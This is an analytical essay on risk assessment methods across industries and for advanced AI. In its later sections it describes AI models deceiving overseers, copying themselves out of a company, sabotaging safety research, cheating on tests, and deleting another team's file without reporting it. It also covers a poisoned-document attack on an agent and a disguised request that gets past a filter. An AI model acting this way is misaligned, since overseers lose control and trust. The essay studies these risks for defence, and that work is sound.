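In cybersecurity, even good records of attacks go out of date quickly. Log4j, a widely used logging program, had a serious flaw for about eight years before it was publicly disclosed in December 2021. Attackers were scanning the internet for the flaw within days, so a company's record of attacks from November was a poor guide to December. Analysts draw attack trees, which are fault trees with the attacker's goal at the top, and multiply estimates of how often attackers will try, how often they will succeed and what each success will cost. They also pay testers to break in. European rules require many important banks to go through realistic test attacks at least every three years.

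The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) similarly requires every American nuclear plant to be able to repel a "design-basis threat", a specified set of attackers and weapons, and it tests the guards with mock assaults. The NRC can do this without knowing the probability of an attack. As with design-basis accidents, however, a plant that passes can still be vulnerable to an attack outside the specification.

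Nuclear war is the hardest case. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study that Congress requested, describes several ways to model an opponent. In game theory, the analyst works out each side's best move given what the other side wants, knows and can do. Adversarial risk analysis replaces fixed assumptions about the opponent with probability distributions over its goals, resources and beliefs, which the analyst uses to calculate how likely each move is. This method suits a confrontation with one known government better than one with a scattered set of terrorists.

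Researchers have tried a related model on a real conflict, between the Philippine government and an insurgent group on the island of Mindanao. They simulated three years of each side's choices in response to the other. They then compared the results with actual events, which nobody can do for a model of nuclear war.

Martin Hellman, an engineer who briefed the National Academies' committee, instead sets upper and lower limits on the probability of nuclear war. A 1 percent chance per day is clearly too high, since the world would have less than a 3 percent chance of getting through a year. One in a million per year seems to him far too low. He moves both limits inward by factors of ten until he can no longer rule out what remains, and arrives at roughly 1 percent a year. Two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949. At 10 percent a year, the chance of 77 years without nuclear war is about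 1 in 3,000. At 1 percent it is 46 percent, and at 0.1 percent it is 93 percent, so the historical record is evidence against 10 percent but can't settle which of the lower figures is closer.

The National Academies doubted that an overall probability would help policymakers much, and recommended risk analysis for smaller questions, such as how reliably a detector at a border crossing would notice radiation. They also suggested comparing options rather than relying on absolute risks. This works well for equipment such as a pump, but comparing two defences against an attacker requires predicting how the attacker will respond to each. The comparison in the example of the two entrances was wrong even though all the measured rates were correct.

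A follow-up, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), examined how American agencies assess these risks. The Department of Homeland Security uses PRA for terrorism, with three categories of attacker and hundreds of possible weapons and materials. US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, qualitatively assesses whether deterrence might fail. Its analysts update the assessment daily for each nuclear-armed adversary, and officials briefed the president on it at least twice early in the war in Ukraine. The committee found that other agencies either did not know about these two efforts or dismissed them.

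The committee also found that the Pentagon's models of nuclear explosions concentrate on immediate military effects and omit most social, economic and long-term damage, much as SOARCA omitted abandoned land. Cold War planners gave little attention even to broken glass, although at Hiroshima and Nagasaki windows broke over nearly 16 times the area of serious structural damage.

### Comparing the fields

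| Field | Data | Knowledge of how accidents happen | Adversary | Fixed requirements and probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Good for parts, sparse for meltdowns | Good, but weaker once fuel melts | Only in sabotage, which regulators treat separately | Both |
| Chemical plants | Good for some equipment, poor for human error | Good for short pipes, poor for spills onto water | Only in sabotage | Fixed scenarios in the US, probability limits in the Netherlands |
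| Large banks | Plentiful for loans, sparse for crises | Partial, because depositors and markets react | None, but banks adapt to the test | A fixed recession for capital, probabilities for everyday trading losses |
| Submarine flooding | Detailed records for each part | Good | None within SUBSAFE | Verifiable evidence only, for certification |
| Cybersecurity | Plentiful, but soon out of date | Good for known flaws | Yes | Required defences and test attacks, plus loss estimates |
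| Nuclear war and terrorism | Almost none | Good for blast, poor for decisions and lasting effects | Yes | Mostly judgment and war games, with PRA for terrorism |

Probabilities are most useful where parts fail at roughly the same rate from year to year. Understanding how an accident can happen isn't enough to estimate its probability. The seven teams knew how a truck can drive off with a hose attached, but they had no good data on how often drivers do it.

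Where rates are unknown or people change their behaviour, regulators rely more on fixed tests. They can enforce these without agreeing on a probability, which helps when estimates differ by a factor of 14,000. But someone still has to decide which recession, intruder or leak is severe enough to test, and that requires a rough view of what is likely. Fixed tests also protect best against hazards that cannot adapt to them, such as weak pipe joints in a submarine. A bank can rearrange its loans in response to a test, and an attacker can try another door.

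## Building accident scenarios for advanced AI

Engineers drawing an event tree for a reactor can work from a plan of the plant that shows every pump and pipe. Advanced AI systems have no such plan, because developers train them on data instead of assembling them from parts they designed. People can also use the same system to write software, give medical advice or plan a crime, so its failures aren't limited to one task. Researchers have therefore had to find other starting points for their scenarios, and one early attempt started from the catastrophe and worked backward.

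### A fault tree for superintelligence

*A model of pathways to artificial superintelligence catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) presents a fault tree for a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than people in every respect. In this scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. Each version builds a better one, until an AI powerful enough to take over the world does something catastrophic. The fault tree includes six conditions that must all hold for the catastrophe to occur.

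| Condition | What might prevent it |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence | Physical limits, or limits on what people can build |
| People build a seed AI | Review boards that stop dangerous projects |
| Containment fails | Restrictions built into the AI, other AIs that police it, or technology that helps people keep up with it |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | Research on AI safety |
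| The AI does not make its own goals safe | Very intelligent minds may tend to become cooperative, as a few writers have argued |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting | A threat it takes seriously, though the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that any threat would work |

One working barrier would therefore be enough to prevent the catastrophe. The logic is less clear lower in the tree, where Barrett and Baum divide containment into stopping an AI from becoming superintelligent and stopping a superintelligence from taking over. They write that containment fails if either fails, but in the next sentence they say both must fail. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that containment fails would be 19 percent under the first version and 1 percent under the second.

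They acknowledged a similar doubt about safe goals. Nobody knew whether a seed AI would need several safeguards at once or only one, so they labelled those points in the tree "AND/OR?". For a reactor, an engineer could answer such a question by tracing the pipes.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities and offered the tree mainly as a guide to possible interventions. The tree covers only accidents in which an AI improves itself and takes over. It leaves out, for example, a company gradually losing the ability to check its AI's work or a terrorist getting help from a chatbot.

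Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, thought fault trees and event trees might be too simple on their own, because an AI catastrophe would also involve economic and political pressures. They suggested companies start with a bow-tie diagram, which has an undesired event in the middle, causes on the left, consequences on the right and barriers on both sides. One of their examples is a model that copies itself during training, perhaps by persuading someone to give it access to more hardware. To prevent that, the company could disconnect the model from outside networks and require several people to approve any access. If the model copied itself anyway, the company might not know whether it had found every copy, so it would need automatic detection and a response plan.

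A company that checks these barriers one at a time could miss that disconnecting a model is much harder once its own engineers rely on the model to write and run code. A bow-tie diagram also starts from an event that somebody already fears, so it is a poor way to discover new ones.

### Listing what an AI system can do

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, tried to make the search more systematic. In their method, analysts work through a list with four main headings. The first three describe the AI system: its capabilities (such as planning), its knowledge of particular fields (such as cybersecurity) and its access to the world (such as an internet connection). The fourth covers the parts of society that the system could harm. Each heading branches into narrower ones and eventually into individual hazards. The published hazards are only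 examples, and analysts must add those that fit the system they are assessing.

For each item, the analyst imagines it at the highest level plausible for the system, with everything else unchanged, and asks what new harm becomes possible. The analyst also considers whether the AI could do something harmful very well or do something useful badly. These two kinds of failure can combine, as when a system that plans well but overlooks side effects carries out a bad plan efficiently. The analyst can then consider items in combination. For example, strong reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network could together make an attack possible that none of them would allow alone.

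These questions work much like the guide words in a HAZOP and share its main weakness. They can't show when the search is complete, so analysts have to write down why they think they have looked far enough. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is sensible for a first survey, but a company deciding whether a particular safeguard is good enough will need more detail.

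Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a different list. It describes each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and how far it reaches, and then traces how the harm could happen. Two teams using different lists would probably find some different scenarios, which is a reason to use more than one list.

### One pathway from hazard to harm

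Once analysts have identified a hazard, they trace how it could lead to harm. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an AI system that adds outside documents to its reference library. Someone plants a document that contains false data or hidden instructions. The system later consults it during routine work and sends private information to the wrong person.

The same weakness could cause a much larger accident. Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to plan maintenance and draft instructions for switching power lines on and off. The probabilities below are invented.

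| Step | Barrier | Chance that the barrier fails or is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker plants a false equipment manual on a supplier's website | The supplier's security | 1 in 10 per year |
| The agent adds the manual to its library | Software that screens new documents | 1 in 10 |
| The agent drafts an instruction that would overload a line | A separate program that tests each draft on a model of the network | 1 in 10 |
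| An engineer carries out the instruction | The engineer's own review | 1 in 10 |
| The overload spreads and blacks out a region | Automatic switches that disconnect overloaded lines | 1 in 100 |
| The blackout outlasts the hospitals' fuel and patients die | Emergency fuel deliveries, and a restart using power from neighbouring networks | 1 in 10 |

Multiplying these figures gives 1 in 10 million per year, which is too low if the barriers can fail together. For example, the engineer might read the agent's explanation of the instruction, which relies on the same false manual. If that raises the chance of approval from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2, the accident becomes five times as likely. Rasmussen's team also wrongly assumed independence when it treated the errors of reactor operators looking at the same gauge as unrelated.

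Wisakanto and colleagues also list mechanisms, called propagation operators, by which a harm could grow as it spreads. One is the accumulation of many small harms. Another is correlation, in which many organisations have the same weakness because they use similar systems. If twenty electricity companies used this agent and trusted the same supplier, one false manual could reach all of them. The blackout could cover a much larger area, and the neighbouring networks might have no power to share.

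The framework lets analysts choose one of nine likelihood bands, from 1 in 10 or more to less than 1 in a trillion, rather than estimate an exact probability. They also choose one of six severity bands, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with separate scales for deaths, economic losses and environmental damage. A spreadsheet converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they can hide important changes. The fivefold increase in the blackout example, for instance, might not move the scenario up a band.

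The results go into a report card. If analysts still disagree after comparing their reasons, the card uses the highest well-justified estimate. This protects against complacency, but Siu and colleagues advise analysts to be realistic and leave caution to the decision-maker.

Each category on the card also takes the risk level of its worst scenario, which can make the total risk look too low. If a hundred independent scenarios each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the same disaster, the total chance is about 1 in 100, but the card would show the same risk level as for a single scenario. Nuclear analysts avoid this by adding the scenarios' frequencies. Wisakanto and colleagues do provide a second table that counts the scenarios in each combination of bands, so a careful reader could notice that there are a hundred.

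*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls the framework "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of the paper's co-authors. User tests of the spreadsheet were only starting when the framework came out, and its developers left future studies to test whether different analysts reach similar results. That is the test most worth doing, given how the seven European teams disagreed about one ammonia plant.

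### Losing control without a broken part

The blackout scenario is a chain of failed barriers. STPA, which treats safety as a control problem, can also find accidents in which every part works as designed. Touzet and colleagues sketch how STPA could apply to releasing a language model. In their example, an automated filter checks whether the model's answers follow the company's rules, and a policy team monitors the model after release and can overrule the filter. A user disguises a request for dangerous laboratory instructions, and the filter approves it. The team steps in too late, and the user learns how to make a new pathogen.

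The obvious remedy is a better filter, but the company could also address the delay identified in the analysis by holding suspicious answers until a person has read them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) treats badly timed commands as a particular concern because AI systems and the people who control them can act at very different speeds.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analyzed more fully what can go wrong inside a company whose engineers use AI agents to write code. They use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the AI's changes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm. They built a model of a typical company from public documents and assumed that it already had monitoring, restricted access and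 human review.

In their diagram, a safety team oversees the engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and the agent changes the company's code. Commands flow down and information flows back up. One unsafe action would be for the safety team to shut the agent down too late, perhaps because approval takes too long or the warning is waiting in a queue. The companies' public material mentions a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. An agent that acts once every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time.

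Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. They found four ways good safeguards could weaken.

- Safeguards loosen together. As the agent writes more code, managers grant more exceptions and remove alarms that never catch anything, while the reviewers have more to read.
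- The company upgrades the model, but the monitoring is still tuned to the old one.
- The agent's work becomes the standard for judging its later work, because it has written many of the tests and much of the documentation.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before its code, so they check whether the two match and don't form their own view.

The first is a slow kind of common-cause failure. A company might count four safeguards and not notice that the same pressure to work faster was weakening all of them.

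Carlucci and colleagues had no inside data, so they couldn't show that any of this happens in practice. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and they warn that this may have skewed the list. FRAM also assumes that nobody is working against the safeguards, so it is poorly suited to studying an AI that deliberately evades them. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their scenarios because there is too little public information about how often things go wrong. Instead, they want companies to report figures such as the time between a warning and a response, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. An auditor could check these figures without estimating any probabilities, much as the Navy checks the paperwork for a submarine's valves.

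### Arguing that a system is safe

AI companies and researchers have put more effort into safety cases than into maps of scenarios. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its author divides the main claim into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and looks for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be wrong.

Suppose a company claims that its model is too weak to help with a serious cyberattack. It can't attack a real power grid to check this, so it tests the model on practice exercises. Touzet and colleagues point out that the company is then testing a related claim in place of the original, which nobody can test. The replacement may be reasonable, but the exercises don't show how an attack would unfold. A map of scenarios would include who might attack, where they would need help, which defences they would meet and what would happen if those defences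 failed.

A safety case needs only enough evidence to support its claim. In the blackout example, the company might argue that the agent is safe because an engineer approves every instruction. A good defeater would be that the engineer trusts the agent's explanation. The company would then have to improve the review or find another argument, but it could do either without considering the hospitals' fuel.

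Nancy Leveson warns that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to look for evidence that supports their view. She thinks they would do better to try to show that the system is unsafe. Wisakanto and colleagues add that authors may choose a convenient description of how people will use a system, one that leaves out awkward risks.

A list of scenarios can be long and detailed without showing why the remaining risk is acceptable. Touzet and colleagues therefore want companies to use scenarios as evidence in a safety case, for example to support a company's claim that it has found the main hazards.

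### Stories and exercises

Some of the best-known AI scenarios are stories. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows an invented American company whose AI agents speed up its research. China steals one of the models, and the company's staff later find signs that their newest AI is deceiving them. In one of the story's two endings, the company carries on and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it goes back to a model whose reasoning people can read, and the company's leaders stay in control.

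AI 2027 is good at showing who would have to make a decision and how little they might know at the time, but it is much less useful as a forecast of a whole sequence of events. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the story has about an 11 percent chance of coming true. Its authors said 2027 was their single most likely year for the main developments, but their median estimates were somewhat later. US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it, which is evidence that the story reached people in power, but not that it changed a decision.

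The authors also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies or the AIs themselves. Intelligence Rising is a similar role-playing game about competition to develop AI. Its organisers reviewed 43 games played over four years and stressed how destabilising races were and how much depended on cybersecurity. Both lessons are plausible, but the organisers also wrote the rules, and those rules may have encouraged players to race.

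Government exercises have had clearer results on narrower problems. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran two tabletop exercises in which officials and company staff worked through security incidents involving AI. The agency used lessons from the exercises in a guide, published in January 2025, on how companies and the government should share information during such an incident. The exercises therefore changed preparations, though they dealt with attacks on AI systems and not with an AI that had escaped control.

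Preparing for loss of control is harder. The research organisation RAND ran an exercise in which people playing senior American officials had to respond to cyberattacks on Los Angeles before they knew who or what was responsible. Officials can threaten a foreign government, but a threat may have no effect on an AI acting on its own. Another RAND team has recommended that governments and companies agree in advance on warning signs, who should raise the alarm and how to contain the system.

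People building accident scenarios for advanced AI would first need to agree on what counts as an emergency. Carlucci and colleagues note that some researchers use "loss of control" only for a permanent loss, while others include temporary departures from intended behaviour. An emergency plan needs the broader definition, because nobody will know on the first day whether the loss is permanent.

### What the rules require

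The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the most direct requirements. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models agree to develop scenarios for each serious risk they identify, and to model and estimate those risks. The code covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define the term and that experts disagree on its meaning. A company could probably satisfy the wording with a fault tree, a spreadsheet of bands or something much simpler.

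American state laws focus on publication. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. They must also regularly send the state summaries of how they assess the risks from using models internally. New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents when it takes effect on January 1, 2027. An Illinois law takes effect at the same time and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

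Companies had already begun to publish frameworks voluntarily. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 developers promised to set limits on the risks they would accept. Most frameworks list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would trigger. This is useful for deciding when to act, but a capability is only the start of a scenario. A regulator who knows that a model can find flaws in software can't tell from that alone who would exploit them, or whether the victims would fix them in time.

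Carlucci and colleagues checked the companies' public documents and the law for missing parts of the control system. They found detailed descriptions of monitoring and access controls, but much less about who was in charge. For example, they found mention of someone who could expand the use of a model before an audit was complete, but of nobody who could restrict it. Companies may have such a person without saying so, but an outsider can't tell. In an emergency, the authority to restrict a model's use is probably more important than the authority to expand it.

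### Scenarios in a company's own report

Anthropic's February 2026 report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 resembles a list of accident scenarios more than a typical framework does. It concerns sabotage, in which a model misuses its access inside an organisation in ways that make later disasters more likely. The scenarios include a model that deliberately does poor safety research, one that corrupts its successors' training data, one that copies itself out of the company and operates independently, and one that keeps running on the company's own computers without supervision.

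The report is still mainly a safety case. Anthropic's staff argue that the model shows no sign of pursuing consistent harmful goals and isn't good enough at deception to invalidate that evidence. They also argue that safeguards would make sabotage harder. They conclude that the risk is "very low but not negligible" but don't give a probability.

These scenarios are more specific than the ones in Barrett and Baum's tree, and engineers can test some of the barriers, for instance by checking whether monitoring would detect a model copying its own files. But the argument is mostly about whether the model would attempt sabotage and whether anyone would catch it, and much less about what would happen after that. It is something like a Level 1 analysis of a nuclear plant, which ends when the core is damaged and doesn't calculate the harm to the public.

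## Putting numbers on AI accident scenarios

When Anthropic calls a risk "very low but not negligible", readers have to guess whether that means one in a hundred or one in a million. A few researchers have tried to give figures for scenarios ranging from one step of a cyberattack to the loss of human control over AI. They have less evidence for the larger scenarios.

### One step of a cyberattack

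AI companies regularly test their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked security specialists to convert a benchmark score into a probability, because the score alone does not measure risk. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, a research organisation that wants AI companies to manage risk as other dangerous industries do.

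In their scenario, criminals trick someone at a large American company with a personalised email, install malicious software, spread through the company's network and steal data or money. The specialists estimated only the chance that the criminals succeed in making and installing the software. Professional forecasters had put that chance at 25 percent if the criminals did not use AI.

The specialists looked at five hacking puzzles from a benchmark called Cybench. For each puzzle, they assumed it was the hardest one the criminals' AI could solve and estimated the criminals' chance of success. They then discussed their answers in two groups and revised them. These are the revised estimates for the four easier puzzles.

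| Fastest human team's time on the puzzle | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours | 55–60% | 33% |

Overall, the study estimated the chance at 30 to 35 percent with early 2025 models and 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve all of Cybench.

Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B replied that real attacks are messier than puzzles and that few criminals know how to use an AI well. An experiment that gave an AI to some people but not others and compared their success might settle this disagreement, but testing the AI on more puzzles would not.

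The estimates for the harder puzzles come from only five people, because some specialists left early and two had misunderstood the question. Discussion also seems to have brought the estimates within each group closer together. One member of Group B first answered 75 percent for the easiest puzzle and then changed it to 30. In 1990, the NRC had kept its experts from discussing their probabilities to avoid this effect.

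Anthropic has since reported that Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of Cybench, according to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis 2026). By the specialists' estimates, criminals with such a model would succeed 40 to 65 percent of the time. But Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found that 37 percent of their passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5 percent to 26.1 percent. A criminal trying to break into a particular company would have no published solution to look up, so a score that includes cheating probably overstates how much the model would help.

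### From one step to yearly losses

SaferAI's researchers then extended the approach to whole attacks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. For example, if 100 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI attracts another 50 gangs and raises the success rate to 3 percent, the expected loss rises to $22.5 million a year.

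Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models, ranging from amateur phishing (fraudulent emails) to spying by the most capable governments. They used police, industry and news data to estimate each risk without AI, then estimated how it would change with the best AI of late 2025 and with an AI that could solve every task in two benchmarks.

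Nine security specialists gave estimates for one scenario, in which criminals lock a small company's files and demand a ransom. This scenario required about 50 estimates from each person, so the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight scenarios. The model generated estimates in the role of five imaginary experts, and a human specialist checked them for implausible values.

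The team compared the model with the human experts on the ransom scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. Multiplying the quantities compounds such errors, so if three are each 70 percent too low, their product is about 37 times too small. The experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

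Current AI raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. It appeared to reduce the loss in the other two, government spying and ransom attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, but part of the reduction came from how the estimates expressed uncertainty. The estimates without AI included a small chance of very high values, which raised the average. The language model's estimates with AI often covered a narrower range that left out those values, so the average fell even where the model predicted that AI would make little difference.

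Current AI increased the risk from phishing the most, yet neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The models also assume that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and describe them as a starting point for debate. That is reasonable, but people can check a figure more easily than a word like "significant". If a model predicts ten times as much damage and losses stay flat, people can see that it was wrong.

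Their simulation handles one kind of dependence well. Each run takes all its inputs from a single expert, so someone who is pessimistic about everything produces a very pessimistic total.

### Biological attacks and borrowed losses

In 2025, Luca Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, considered what it would imply about terrorism if a laboratory test found that AI raised the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

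These figures imply that an average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people, and in most years there would be no extra deaths. The historical record can't show which probability is right, because a decade without such an epidemic has a 98.5 percent chance at the lower rate and a 90 percent chance at the higher one. The estimate depends mainly on judgments about how many people would try and how far an outbreak would spread, neither of which a laboratory test measures.

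Elija Perrier of the University of Technology Sydney proposed in 2025 that analysts who lack data on AI losses borrow the distribution of losses from a similar phenomenon, but choosing that phenomenon is difficult. In Sornette and colleagues' data on nuclear incidents, the chance of a loss of at least *S* dollars is proportional to 1/*S*^0.7. If AI accidents followed that pattern, about 1 in 130 would cost at least a thousand times as much as the smallest ones counted. With an exponent of 1.5, about 1 in 32,000 would. Records of small AI accidents could help analysts choose between these exponents, but only if large accidents follow the same pattern as small ones.

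### A 12.8 percent chance of losing control

In a preprint posted in June 2026, analysts put the chance that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8 percent, with a 90 percent range of 11.3 to 14.4 percent. They used a bow-tie diagram with six threats on the left, each with two or three barriers. To find a threat's contribution, they multiplied its probability by the probability that each barrier fails, and then added the six contributions:

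P(loss of control) = Σ tᵢ × fᵢ₁ × fᵢ₂ × fᵢ₃

Here tᵢ is the chance that threat *i* arises, and each *f* is the chance that one of its barriers fails. The table shows their central values.

| Threat | Chance that it arises | Chance that each barrier fails | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | 60%, 40%, 45% | 1.6% |
| An AI gathers power and resources | 18% | 50%, 55%, 40% | 2.0% |
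| An AI deceives its overseers about its goals | 20% | 60%, 50%, 45% | 2.7% |
| People can no longer correct an AI's values | 12% | 55%, 50%, 45% | 1.5% |
| An AI defeats attempts to shut it down | 14% | 65%, 60%, 40% | 2.2% |
| People use an obedient AI as a weapon | 10% | 45%, 55% | 2.5% |

Before rounding, the contributions add up to 12.4 percent. The published median is slightly higher because some of the inputs could be further above their central value than below it.

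The range is far too narrow. The simulation drew each input independently, so errors in the inputs largely cancelled out. But the six threats all depend on how capable AI becomes and how hard it is to make safe, so someone who underestimates one has probably underestimated the others. In the analysts' own sensitivity test, setting all six threat probabilities to the bottom of their ranges gives 8.2 percent, and setting them all to the top gives 17.9 percent. Both are well outside the published range.

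Errors in the barrier estimates could also be related, because methods for keeping an AI's goals safe and limits on computing power each protect against three of the threats. If every threat and barrier estimate were too high or too low together, the analysts' inputs would give a 90 percent range of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. In reality, the errors are probably partly related. The analysts acknowledge that they assumed independence, but they still treat the narrow range as a sign that the result is robust.

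The total also depends on the number of barriers in the diagram. Weaponisation is the least likely threat, but it makes the second-largest contribution because it has only two barriers. Adding a third barrier that failed half the time would halve weaponisation's contribution and cut the total to about 11 percent. It is also unclear why using an obedient AI as a weapon should count as losing control of it.

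There is little evidence for the inputs. The analysts estimated the chance that an AI escapes from a closed test environment partly from role-playing games in which one person pretended to be an AI and tried to persuade another to release it. They inferred the 18 percent chance of power-seeking partly from a survey in which the median researcher gave human extinction a 5 percent chance. Those researchers had presumably already considered what people might do to prevent a disaster, so multiplying by the chances that the barriers fail may count the same protection twice. The analysts note that their result agrees with expert opinion, but this is weak support because they took many of their inputs from those experts.

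### What "expected severity" measures

The same preprint gives an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, but the published inputs show that the analysts misinterpret this figure. They describe it as the severity if people have already lost control, and conclude that emergency measures would keep the average harm low to moderate.

The diagram has six consequences, rated from 7 to 10, each with two or three barriers of its own. The collapse of infrastructure, for example, has a rating of 8, and its barriers fail 45 and 50 percent of the time, so it contributes 8 × 0.45 × 0.5 = 1.8. The six contributions add up to about 14.1. Multiplying this by the 12.8 percent chance of losing control, as the preprint's formula does, gives 1.80, close to the published 1.85. The score is low mainly because people probably keep control, so it doesn't show that the emergency measures would work well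 if they lost it.

Without that multiplication, the score is about 14 on a scale that stops at 10, because the analysts added six consequences. Probabilities are easier to interpret than this score. After a loss of control, the chance of at least one of the six consequences is about 85 percent, using the preprint's inputs and again assuming independence. The chance of the consequence that covers human disempowerment or extinction is about 23 percent.

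The published range for severity, 1.75 to 1.96, also conflicts with the formula. The formula includes the probability of losing control, which varies by about 12 percent either way, so severity should vary at least as much, but it varies by only about 6 percent. The simulation may have used a fixed probability when calculating severity.

### Tegmark and the first atomic test

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a prominent campaigner for limits on AI, proposed in May 2025 that companies should, before releasing a very advanced AI, calculate the chance of losing control of it. He called this number the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the American atomic bomb project. He argued that companies should have to give a percentage, and that governments would be more willing to agree on safety rules if several companies reached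 similar figures.

Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists checked whether the explosion could set off a runaway nuclear reaction in the air and burn the atmosphere. They calculated that the hot air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it. Arthur Compton later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physics, denied that anyone had calculated such a probability, saying that physics ruled the disaster out.

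If Bethe was right, the calculation was closer to a deterministic safety analysis than to a PRA. The physicists could compare energy gained with energy lost, but nobody has a similar equation for whether people can control an AI. Even good equations can give wrong answers if an assumption is wrong. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release about 6 megatons of energy, but it released 15. Their estimate was too low because they had assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

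Tegmark's own estimate was about 90 percent. It drew on *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), in which he and three colleagues had weaker AI models try to supervise stronger ones in four games. They rated the models much as chess players are rated. When the stronger model was ahead by about 400 points, a gap at which the stronger chess player would expect to score 91 percent, the supervisor succeeded in 52 percent of debates. It succeeded only 9 to 14 percent of the time in the other three games: one with hidden roles, one with concealed flaws in computer code, and a war game.

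These experiments are useful because other researchers can repeat them and see whether better supervision raises the success rate. But losing a game doesn't mean a company would lose control of a real AI, because it could also use human reviewers, restrict the AI's access or decide not to build it. A 90 percent failure rate in a game is better understood as an estimate of how often one barrier would fail.

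Anthropic's report on sabotage, published nine months after Tegmark's proposal, still gave no percentage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an update of a 2025 research agenda that Tegmark contributed to, describes assessing loss of control as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". It also finds that researchers can increasingly study what AI systems are able and inclined to do, and that current systems are not capable enough to cause a loss of control. So a company could already report measurements for some steps in a scenario, even if it can't defend a probability for the whole scenario.

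### Measured rates of misbehaviour

Some of those measurements now exist. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a typical case. An agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

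The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each version of a scenario five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Differences this large are useful to a company choosing an agent. They also show that a single rate for "AI" would be of little use, and that a rate can be outdated as soon as a developer releases a new model.

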